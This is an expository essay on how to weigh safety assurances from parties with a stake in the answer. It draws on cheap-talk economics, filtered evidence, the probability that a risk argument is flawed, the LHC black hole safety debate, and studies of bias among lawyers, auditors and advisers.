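How much the phrase conveys depends on the speaker's threshold, which listeners seldom know. If the threshold were 2%, the phrase would have ruled out 4% as well and left an average of 0.55%. It would have conveyed nothing from someone with a threshold of 30%, because that person would have said it in all four cases. If this listener thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 4.8% or 30%, the 20% case gets half the weight of each of the others, and the expected probability falls only to 4.3%.

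Asking an executive for a risk estimate instead of reassurance works only if the executive is willing to report it honestly. Suppose the estimate is 1%, and the executive knows that the public will refuse anything above 0.1%. If the executive badly wants to go ahead, they have a reason to say 0.05%, so a public that can't check the figure has reason not to believe it.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from such statements. In the model, a sender who knows the facts sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both of them. The sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges get broader as their interests diverge.

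In a standard example, a product's safety is a number *s*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to use the product to degree *s*, while the seller wants the listener to use it to degree *s* + 0.1. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual use and their own ideal. If the listener took exact reports at face value, the seller would overstate *s* by 0.1. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the seller would then add 0.2, and no exact report could stay believable.

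The seller can still credibly say "low" or "high". Let *a* be the boundary between them. A listener who hears "low" chooses the middle of the lower range, a/2, and one who hears "high" chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + a)/2. For the seller to be honest on both sides of the boundary, a seller exactly on it must not care which word to use, which means that the seller's ideal there lies halfway between the listener's two choices:

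a + 0.1 = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]

The solution is a = 0.3, so the listener chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A seller whose product has a safety of 0.25 would like the listener to choose 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the seller truthfully says "low", because saying "high" would exaggerate the product's safety by more than the seller wants.

The seller calls 70% of all products "high", from the barely adequate to the perfect, and the listener can't learn anything more precise. If the seller wanted only 0.01 more use than the listener did, up to seven grades would be credible. If the difference were 0.25 or more, no grade would be credible. In general, cheap talk about a single quantity can work only if the expert's incentive to exaggerate isn't too large (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2006).

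The model assumes that the seller knows the exact truth, that the listener knows how biased the seller is, and that lying brings no penalty or loss of reputation. These assumptions only partly fit an AI company, which may itself be unsure of the risk and will want people to believe it again next year.

Cheap-talk models also allow a worse outcome, which economists call *babbling*. If listeners ignore everything a speaker says, the speaker has no reason to be truthful, and the listeners are then right to ignore them. A public that dismisses every company statement about risk may therefore be encouraging companies to make uninformative ones.

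### What silence means

A seller who can produce a document is in a stronger position than one who can only talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, where people can lie freely, with models of verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold information but can't falsify it, and places real cases between the two. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman introduced verifiable disclosure models in 1981. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), Milgrom gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one furnace's low lifetime costs. A sensible customer will wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

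Under the right conditions, the public can infer a company's test results even when the company withholds them. Suppose four companies have each tested their product, and the results show chances of disaster of 0.1%, 1%, 4% and 20%. The companies can withhold their results but can't forge them. If all four withheld them, the public would assume the average of 6.3% for each, so the three companies with better results than that would gain by publishing. Only the company with the 20% result would then have a reason to stay silent, and the public should infer its result from that. With more companies, this may take several steps. The companies with the best results publish first, which raises the average risk the public assumes for the rest, so the next best publish too, and so on.

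Silence is this telling only if the public knows that the company has a result, publishing it has few drawbacks, and people notice that it is missing. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) studies an adviser who may have looked for evidence and found none, so that silence is ambiguous. Silence is also ambiguous in the example of the four companies if another four never ran the test and outsiders can't tell which ones. A silent company is then either one of the four untested ones, with an average risk of 6.3%, or the one hiding a result of 20%, so the public should put its risk at about 9%. The company with the 20% result looks safer than it is because the other four never ran the test. *Unmitigated* found large companies that were silent about AI risk. Their silence would be much more damning if everyone knew that they had all assessed that risk.

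Che and Kartik also consider how hard an adviser will look for evidence. An adviser who already agrees with the decision maker will share everything but has less reason to search. One who thinks the decision maker is wrong will search harder, partly to persuade and partly because the decision maker will discount anything the adviser says without proof, but will also hide unhelpful findings. On balance, the decision maker does best with an adviser who disagrees at least a little. This applies only to differences of opinion, because an adviser who merely wants a different outcome, without expecting the evidence to support it, has no such hope of persuading anyone. So a developer who sincerely believes that a system is safe, and also profits from it, may be quite a good person to look for evidence, as long as outsiders can check the findings and somebody else looks for evidence the developer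 leaves out.

### A second adviser

Listeners often try to correct for bias by asking someone else. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the truth and speak publicly, in turn. The decision maker knows each expert's bias.

If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision maker should consult only the less biased one, because adding the other gains nothing. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both helps unless both are extremists, who reveal nothing either separately or together. Consulting both can help even when neither expert would have revealed anything alone, but it never reveals the whole truth.

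In the first result, a second opinion doesn't help because both experts in the model know exactly the same facts. The second expert differs only in having a stronger wish to exaggerate. Two AI companies with different data aren't quite in that position. The result also depends on each expert knowing about the other. Krishna and Morgan note that a decision maker who could consult each expert without the other finding out would surely do better than with one alone, which is a good reason to put questions to experts separately.

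A listener sometimes has to choose between an adviser who shares their interests and one who knows more. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) find in *The Choice of Political Advisors* that as the informed adviser's bias grows, a leader who has been consulting both may do better to drop the aligned one, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, it can become better to drop the informed one instead. With AI, there may be no adviser who is both well informed and disinterested.

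### True facts, carefully chosen

An advocate who never lies can still mislead by leaving out facts that point the other way. The true evidence that remains is called *filtered evidence*. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and a clever arguer hired to sell one of them. The arguer may state only true facts, for example that this box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones. A listener who gives each fact its full weight can end up believing almost anything if the arguer has enough facts to choose from.

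Yudkowsky's simpler example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? It depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report:

- If the speaker decided on those three flips before seeing the results, each head doubles the odds, so they are 8 to 1 and the probability is 89%.
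- If the speaker wanted to show you three heads and picked them at random from however many there were, you have learned only that there were at least three. The probability is about 59%.
- If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is about 6%.

The reported facts are the same in all three cases. The listener has to ask how likely a speaker *following that rule* would have been to say these words if the coin favoured heads, and how likely if it favoured tails. A developer who reports three passed safety tests may have run three tests or thirty. The listener can learn more by asking for the full list of tests than by studying the three reports, and more still if the developer published that list before running the tests.

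Often the listener can't find out the rule, but they can still compare the case they have heard with the one they would expect a competent advocate to make if the evidence were evenly balanced. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post says that a better case than that should raise the listener's probability that the advocate is right, and a worse one should lower it. If a company with a large research staff and every reason to prove its product safe offers only a few vague assurances, that is some evidence of danger. Yudkowsky adds that it is also informative when the advocate stops, because the listener then knows there probably aren't many more good points to come.

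Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing an advocate for each side, so that somebody has a motive to present every relevant fact. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as one honest investigator when there are only two possible answers, but less good when a question has many sides or an answer that neither advocate has thought of. He also warns against using "that evidence was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes. People who know a subject well enough to be annoyed by an argument have usually heard the best points on their own side already. They have no reason to imagine that more are being withheld, and the facts the advocate presents still count as evidence.

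Selection matters much less when the listener can check the evidence directly. Suppose a mechanic says that a car's brake pads are worn out, and the buyer then measures them and finds hardly any pad left. If the buyer later learns that the mechanic earns a commission on brake pads, that should barely affect the buyer's opinion of the brakes. In the language of probability, the measurement *screens off* the mechanic's word:

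P(worn | measurement and mechanic's word) = P(worn | measurement)

Checking the evidence rarely makes the speaker's knowledge and motives completely irrelevant. An experienced mechanic may have noticed a fault that measuring the brake pads doesn't reveal, and a car seller eager to close the deal may have invited the buyer to measure only the good wheel.

### Is it fair to bring up a motive?

People who point out that a reassurer stands to gain are often accused of the *ad hominem* fallacy, attacking the person instead of the argument. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes the usual textbook account, in which the "circumstantial" version is alleging that self-interest or dogmatic bias lies behind an opponent's position. Textbooks class this as a fallacy because a motive is supposed to be irrelevant, but Hitchcock disagrees that it is a fallacy.

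*Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* (Bondy, 2016) explains when a speaker's motive is relevant. Speakers often ask us to accept some of their premises on their word alone. Normally we should, because people without an ulterior motive are generally truthful. But if we know that the speaker has a vested interest in our agreement, and nothing else about whether the premises are true, we can justifiably withhold belief. Bondy doubts, however, that facts about the speaker could ever count against the step from premises to conclusion, since anyone can check whether the conclusion follows.

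The critic also has to be careful about what to conclude. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, uses "circumstantial" for a slightly different attack, one that points out a conflict between what people say and what they do. A parent who smokes tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child answers that the parent can't mean it. The child may be right to question the parent's sincerity, though the parent can reply that nicotine is addictive. But it would be a fallacy for the child to conclude that smoking is harmless, because the medical evidence hasn't changed. Walton's test questions include whether the argument depends on the arguer's credibility, and whether the critic is claiming that the arguer is less credible or that the conclusion is false. These questions apply equally well to a financial motive. Someone who moves from "they profit from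 saying it's safe" to "so it's dangerous" makes the same mistake as a child who concludes that smoking is harmless, and also moves past the prior, which the figures at the start of this section ruled out.

In a 1941 essay, excerpted in Futility Closet (2023), C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to a closely related habit, that of assuming an opponent is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. Lewis imagines a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Studying the man's psychology won't show whether this is wishful thinking. You have to go through the sum yourself, and it is worth asking what caused a mistake only if you find one.

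Suppose a man wants you to lend him money on the strength of his bank balance. If he shows you his accounts, you can check the balance without considering his motives. If he won't, his wish for the loan is one of the few relevant things you know. Much of the public argument about AI risk falls between these two cases. A company's safety report might contain a mathematical argument that any specialist can follow, a selection of test results, and a statement about internal data that nobody else has seen. The company's motives don't affect whether the mathematics is valid, but they give a reader reason to ask which results the company left out. They matter most for the statement about internal data, where the reader has little except the company's word.

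Even where motives are relevant, discussing them may not help much. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) that one can invent a bias for either side of almost any question. People who favour regulating technology companies can accuse their opponents of believing Silicon Valley's hype, and those opponents can accuse them of hating technology. Each side thinks the other's bias is obvious and its own is irrelevant. People who are told they might be biased usually know it already, and can't do much about it except feel guilty or return the accusation.

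Alexander is also puzzled about whom to trust when one person has far more at stake than another. A tobacco executive has more to lose than a scientist from a finding that cigarettes are dangerous, so we discount the executive's opinion. But when a medieval king debates with a Jew about whether to expel the Jews from England, the Jew has far more to lose, and it would be perverse to discount the Jew's opinion for that reason. Much of the puzzle goes away if we separate the probability of harm from its size. Having a lot at stake can distort someone's judgement of whether a harm will happen, in either direction, but that person is usually the best authority on how bad the harm would be for them. People who fear losing their livelihood to AI may be no better than anyone else at forecasting what AI will do, but they know a good deal about how badly losing that livelihood would hurt them.

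Alexander still thinks it fair to mention a bias publicly if the listener doesn't know about it, as may be the case when the company that makes a drug also ran the trial. He also thinks it fair if someone can quantify the bias, and if a less biased source is available. By these standards, "AI companies want to make money" is a poor argument, since everyone knows it. A critic makes a better one by telling readers that a reassuring article was written by someone who owns shares in one of those companies, especially if the critic can also name a competent evaluator who doesn't.

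## The chance that a reassuring argument has a hidden flaw

A specialist can check the mathematics in a company's safety report without caring who wrote it. But specialists miss things, so an argument that has passed every check may still be wrong. This matters most when the argument concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is around one in a billion, because very few arguments are that reliable.

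Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The report has estimated P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe *if* the argument is sound. The listener wants P(X), which is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report gives one in a billion and looks very solid, so that the listener puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. Suppose also that the catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and call that one in a thousand too. Then

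P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The probability of catastrophe comes out at just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be a mistake in the report. If the report's figure had been 10%, the same doubts would hardly have changed it.

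The hardest number to supply is P(X | not A), which is roughly the probability the listener would give the danger without the report's argument. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to know it accurately. This number also limits how far distrust of the argument can raise the listener's estimate. A listener who rejected the report entirely would be left with a probability of one in a thousand and no reason to go higher, just as the listener who ignored the interested party stayed at 10%.

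### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model that says which bodies to include and where they are, and a calculation of the asteroid's path. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

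Ord and colleagues give examples of each kind of failure. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, which was far too low because physicists didn't yet know about radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

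Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so the paper uses error rates from other fields. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Many of these wouldn't have changed a paper's conclusion, so 11% is too high a figure for serious flaws. The retraction rate is too low, since it counts only the flaws that somebody noticed. Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw looks generous to a long and novel argument.

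The paper notes that wanting a particular result can bias a model, towards safety for an advocate and towards danger for a protester, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If, for illustration, a conflict of interest makes a serious flaw ten times as likely, raising its probability to one in a hundred, the listener's estimate of the risk rises from about one in a million to about one in 100,000. It may rise further, because people tend to look harder for mistakes in results they dislike, so the mistakes left in a report by someone who hopes to find safety will more often understate the danger. Even so, one in 100,000 is only a hundredth of the 0.1% threshold of the ordinary person in the earlier example, who could therefore distrust the report a good deal and still accept the risk.

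### Can the doubt be removed?

An obvious objection is that uncertainty cuts both ways, since a flawed argument might have overstated the danger. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise, so nearly any doubt about it pushes the figure up. (For the same reason, doubt pulls down an estimate that something is almost certain.)

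Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could satisfy the listener. One reply is that independent arguments reduce the doubt quickly, though they never remove it. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of catastrophe falls to about two in a billion.

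But the arguments have to be independent. If both rest on an assumption with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, that shared weakness alone brings the figure back up to about one in ten million. Repeated checking by similar people can fail in the same way. In 2007 a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and the engineers in four reviews had missed it too.

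Using the formula doesn't mean ruling out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The paper also applies its reasoning to its own method. If there were a 90% chance that the method was wrong and that listeners should take reported risks at face value, the remaining 10% would still raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

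### The collider case

Some people have feared that a particle collider, which smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) follows physicists' answers to this fear over a decade. Johnson, a law professor, thinks the odds of disaster are very slight, but he was uneasy that the answers kept changing.

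In 1999, before a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started up, a panel of physicists estimated that its collisions would be far too weak to make a black hole. They called a collider powerful enough to be dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Their estimate assumed that space has only three dimensions. In 2001, two groups of theorists showed that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN was then preparing, might make black holes, perhaps one every second.

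CERN commissioned a study, which reported in 2003 that any such black holes would quickly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation. Most physicists believed in this radiation, but nobody had observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the theory, wrote with a colleague that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Unruh told a reporter that critics of the LHC had missed the point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. CERN still looked for a safety argument that didn't depend on evaporation.

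Steven Giddings, one of the theorists from 2001, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN made this argument in 2008. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, strike the Earth and other bodies with more energy than the LHC can reach. If such collisions could make a dangerous black hole, they should have done so long ago. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could stay behind. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop a black hole, and identified eight with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. Those stars still exist. They concluded that any stable black holes of the kind the LHC might make would either have destroyed such stars already or grow too slowly to matter.

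The wording grew more confident at each stage of CERN's review, though the evidence stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group, relying on their paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the group's report "proof" and said it excluded any possibility of danger.

Mangano sat on the safety group that relied on his paper. Johnson describes all five members as CERN theorists, but adds that a revised version of their report dropped one member's CERN affiliation. Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, says one member came from outside CERN. CERN's spokesman told Cartlidge that the study had been peer reviewed and that the policy committee consisted of scientists from outside CERN.

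Critics' favourite quotation comes from John Ellis, a member of the group, who told Cartlidge that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". Ellis meant that the same cosmic-ray argument applied to every new speculation, and he added that the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate that its safety arguments were valid. A person with an excellent argument might well talk like this, but if a panel would have said "safe" whatever the truth was, its verdict is no evidence of safety, and a listener has to judge the argument itself.

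### What the physicists had at stake

The physicists would have died with everybody else, and CERN's defenders often asked why people who loved their children would take such a chance. Johnson replies that the physicists might have accepted a small risk that other people would refuse, though nobody suspected them of accepting a large one. Their careers gave them a reason to accept it. CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. Physicists also remembered 1993, when the US Congress cancelled a still larger collider after spending $2 billion, and many of the jobs in their field disappeared. A physicist with private doubts about the LHC had little to gain by voicing them. The doubter would look foolish if the machine proved harmless, and if the protest stopped it from running, nobody could ever show that the doubter had been right.

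Sharing the danger didn't guarantee careful reasoning about it. The 1999 panel also considered strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert the whole Earth into matter like themselves. It used the Moon's survival under cosmic rays to calculate upper limits on the risk. The more cautious limits were about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, which the panel said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such odds. With six billion people alive, a true risk of 1 in 10,000 would have meant 600,000 expected deaths.

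Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, suspects the panel was confused rather than callous. The Moon's survival is strong evidence that the collider was not almost certain to destroy the Earth, but it is much weaker evidence against a smaller risk. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving if the risk were 1 in 10,000. The panel withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation on the basis of the revised report.

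An upper limit on the risk isn't an estimate of it, and Kent stresses that the true risk may have been exactly zero. The cosmic-ray argument deserves a lot of weight because it depends on what nature has already done, and anyone can follow it in outline. CERN's safety group calculated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth alone had equalled about 100,000 LHC programmes. The 2008 paper also had fallback arguments. Black holes should evaporate, but if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would then have stopped those that cosmic rays made. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, white dwarfs provided evidence that the damage they could do was limited.

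Ord and colleagues judge these layers much stronger together than any one alone, but they still didn't think the report should settle the question. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety case has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think somebody should have argued for a figure that low instead of assuming it. A defender of CERN could fairly answer that a flaw in one layer would leave the others intact, but how much that helps depends on whether the layers share assumptions. Kent warns that for strangelets they did, because the limits drawn from astronomy relied partly on the same theory as the other arguments.

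The LHC has since run for years without disaster, from 2015 at close to its full design energy. This is evidence against the view that a quick catastrophe was likely. It is almost no evidence about small risks, because we would also expect a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world to run safely. It also doesn't rule out a slow disaster, since on one of Giddings and Mangano's assumptions a black hole might need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

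Survival is also an unreliable sign of safety because nobody would be left to observe a catastrophe. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the safety case for Brookhaven's collider had ignored this. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, but by then the collider had been running for five years with this gap in its safety case.

### A critical team, and a court

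Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommends giving the work to two teams, one to make the case for safety and the other to look for flaws in it. Kent wrote the paper as a contribution from the second team. In it, Kent points out that the Brookhaven experiment would collide gold with gold, but the panel inferred its risk limits from the Moon's survival of collisions involving iron. If iron is a poor substitute for gold, the Moon's survival sets no useful limit.

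Kent later added that society should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate. Setting the limit first would prevent scientists from choosing one after seeing what their calculations could support. The limit Kent suggests is much harder to defend. He scales up from British rules on nuclear waste and concludes that the risk of human extinction should be well below one in a million billion per year. By Ord and colleagues' formula, an argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed could meet that limit only if the danger were below one in a trillion even if the argument were flawed. Kent concedes that strict limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments.

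In a small field, the members of a critical team may have the same friends and employers as the people they are checking. Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, would therefore bring in judges. A judge can find out who paid the assessors, whether colleagues punished dissent, how new the theory is and which assumptions nobody has tested, even though a judge can't settle a dispute about black holes. Courts can also compel witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over documents. Johnson wants a test that either side could win, so that it protects the public without halting every experiment that somebody fears.

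Physicists were not persuaded. Don Lincoln, who worked on an LHC experiment, told Cartlidge that he would hate to see a project's fate depend on "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact", and Ellis said that a court couldn't avoid asking whether the science was right. They have a point, which the formula makes clearer. Evidence of conflicts and institutional pressure bears on P(not A), the chance that the safety argument is flawed, but much less on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if it is. A judge could use Johnson's test to find that an assurance is weak, but would still need some scientific reason to think the experiment dangerous.

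### When the stated probability is zero

CERN's chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that the laboratory instructed its officials to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. He explained that in quantum mechanics even a pen has a tiny chance of falling through a table, and that the public misunderstands when a physicist admits it. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, objects that critics of the Large Hadron Collider had described a specific way it might cause harm and had never relied on that sort of chance.

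Saying "zero" also spares the speaker an awkward discussion. If the speaker gives a small probability instead, anyone can multiply it by the world's population, as Kent did, and ask whether the expected number of deaths is acceptable. Johnson reports that Ellis replied "Absolutely" when a colleague remarked that he had wisely avoided the word "probability" in a talk on LHC safety.

If P(X | A) is zero, only the second half of the formula, P(X | not A) × P(not A), remains. The listener's risk then comes entirely from the possibility that the speaker is mistaken, which the speaker hasn't estimated. A person who really believed the probability was zero could also never learn otherwise, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

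The physicists supported their estimate of zero risk with calculations and evidence from eight white dwarfs. Less exact arguments, including those of people who now put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0%, leave far more room for error. Suppose a listener gives such an argument a 70% chance of being sound, but would put the risk at 5% if it were unsound. The listener's probability of catastrophe is then 30% of 5%, or 1.5%, which is fifteen times the ordinary person's threshold.

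## Experiments and surveys on how interests affect judgement and research

A company's scientists may believe its product is safe because they work there, or they may have taken the job because they already thought so. Experimenters can separate these explanations by assigning interests to people at random. If two randomly assigned groups read the same evidence and disagree, their different interests probably caused the disagreement.

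### Two sides of one case file

In 1993 George Loewenstein and colleagues gave 160 students the same file on a real lawsuit in Texas. A car had hit a motorcycle, and the motorcyclist wanted $100,000. The driver had been drinking earlier that day, nobody else saw the collision, and the motorcyclist may have been partly at fault. The experimenters assigned each student the role of plaintiff or defendant, then asked them to guess how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', a gap of nearly half the actual award of $30,560 (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019, *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*). Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour.

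In *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) describes a later version of the experiment that tested when the bias arises. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. All of them knew their roles by the time they negotiated, so they had the same reasons to bargain hard. Yet 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, against 6% of the others. People seem to pick up the bias while taking in the evidence, not just when they argue about it.

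The size of this effect is doubtful. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less likely, but by much less than in the original, and their own statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still called the replication successful, though a stricter reader might disagree.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case reduces the bias, at least in classrooms. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had half of a group of 98 business students do this before predicting the award. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents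 to have it but thought they themselves were immune.

Stark and Milyavsky describe a study in which a similar exercise made no difference to practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases, perhaps because the lawyers had more invested in winning. In Stark and Milyavsky's own experiment, with 468 law students acting as counsel, the exercise reduced bias in predictions of the award but not in judgements of what would be fair. So a company that writes down the best reasons for thinking its product is dangerous may improve its forecasts without changing how much risk it considers acceptable.

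A study of 2,000 civil trials in California compared each verdict with the last settlement offer. Plaintiffs did worse at trial than the offer they had refused in 61% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants did worse in only 24% of cases, but at an average cost of $1.14 million. The study covered only disputes that had failed to settle, so these figures overstate how often litigants misjudge a case, and some refusals were probably reasonable bets that lost. Still, judging the defendants only by how often they were wrong would miss most of the cost of their errors.

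### Auditors and their clients

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. Half read that the company had hired them, and the rest read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

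The difference of eight percentage points is not large, but a single sentence in a made-up story produced it. The auditors had no real client to lose, and they had reason to be on their guard because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction. However, the statistical evidence for the difference was only moderately strong, and a related difference in how the auditors valued items in the accounts could have been due to chance.

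The same researchers then tested whether people believe their own biased figures. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated over a company. Afterwards each agent gave the experimenters a valuation that neither the buyer nor the seller would see. Agents earned a bonus if their valuation was close to that of a panel of experts, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

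The agents knew their roles had affected their valuations but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million, but the two groups' valuations were nearly $8 million apart. In another experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and 25% were right.

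The agents' pay arrangements made no significant difference to these private valuations. Agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing if their side did well, were biased too. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of money, but it suggests that being on a side can be enough to bias someone. An AI researcher who has sold all their shares in their employer may therefore still lean towards its view, and an unpaid campaigner may lean the other way.

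### Why disclosure can backfire

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, write that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that disclosure can make matters worse. In their experiment, one person guessed the value of a jar of coins with advice from another. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, but an adviser with a conflict of interest earned more if the guess was high.

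Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can fail. Listeners who learn of the conflict discount the advice less than they should. Advisers may also exaggerate more after disclosing it, because they feel they have given fair warning and expect the listener to discount. In an invented example, a jar holds $20, and an adviser who hides the conflict says $24 and is believed. If the adviser instead discloses it and says $28, and the listener takes off only $2, the listener guesses $26, which is further from the truth than $24.

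Later evidence supports the claim that disclosure fails to protect people better than it supports the claim that disclosure harms them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sunita Sah directly repeated one of their studies in 2019. Like them, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure led listeners to discount the advice more, but she also found little sign that it made their guesses less accurate.

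Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who has taken a drug company's money usually believes the drug works. The reply is plausible, though Cain has a stake in it because he co-authored the original finding.

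Results outside the laboratory are also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reports that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, branded and generic. A 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment from drug companies to prescribers, but led to higher payments to fewer doctors. Deck and Tracy also studied advisers who have a reputation to keep, and suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Such competition would help more with financial advisers, whose clients soon see how their investments do, than with people forecasting a catastrophe.

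### Favourable results and favourable conclusions

A funded study can favour its sponsor in its data or in how its authors interpret the data. Review articles, which summarise other people's studies, leave a lot of room for interpretation. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews for *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 (13%) of the other 75.

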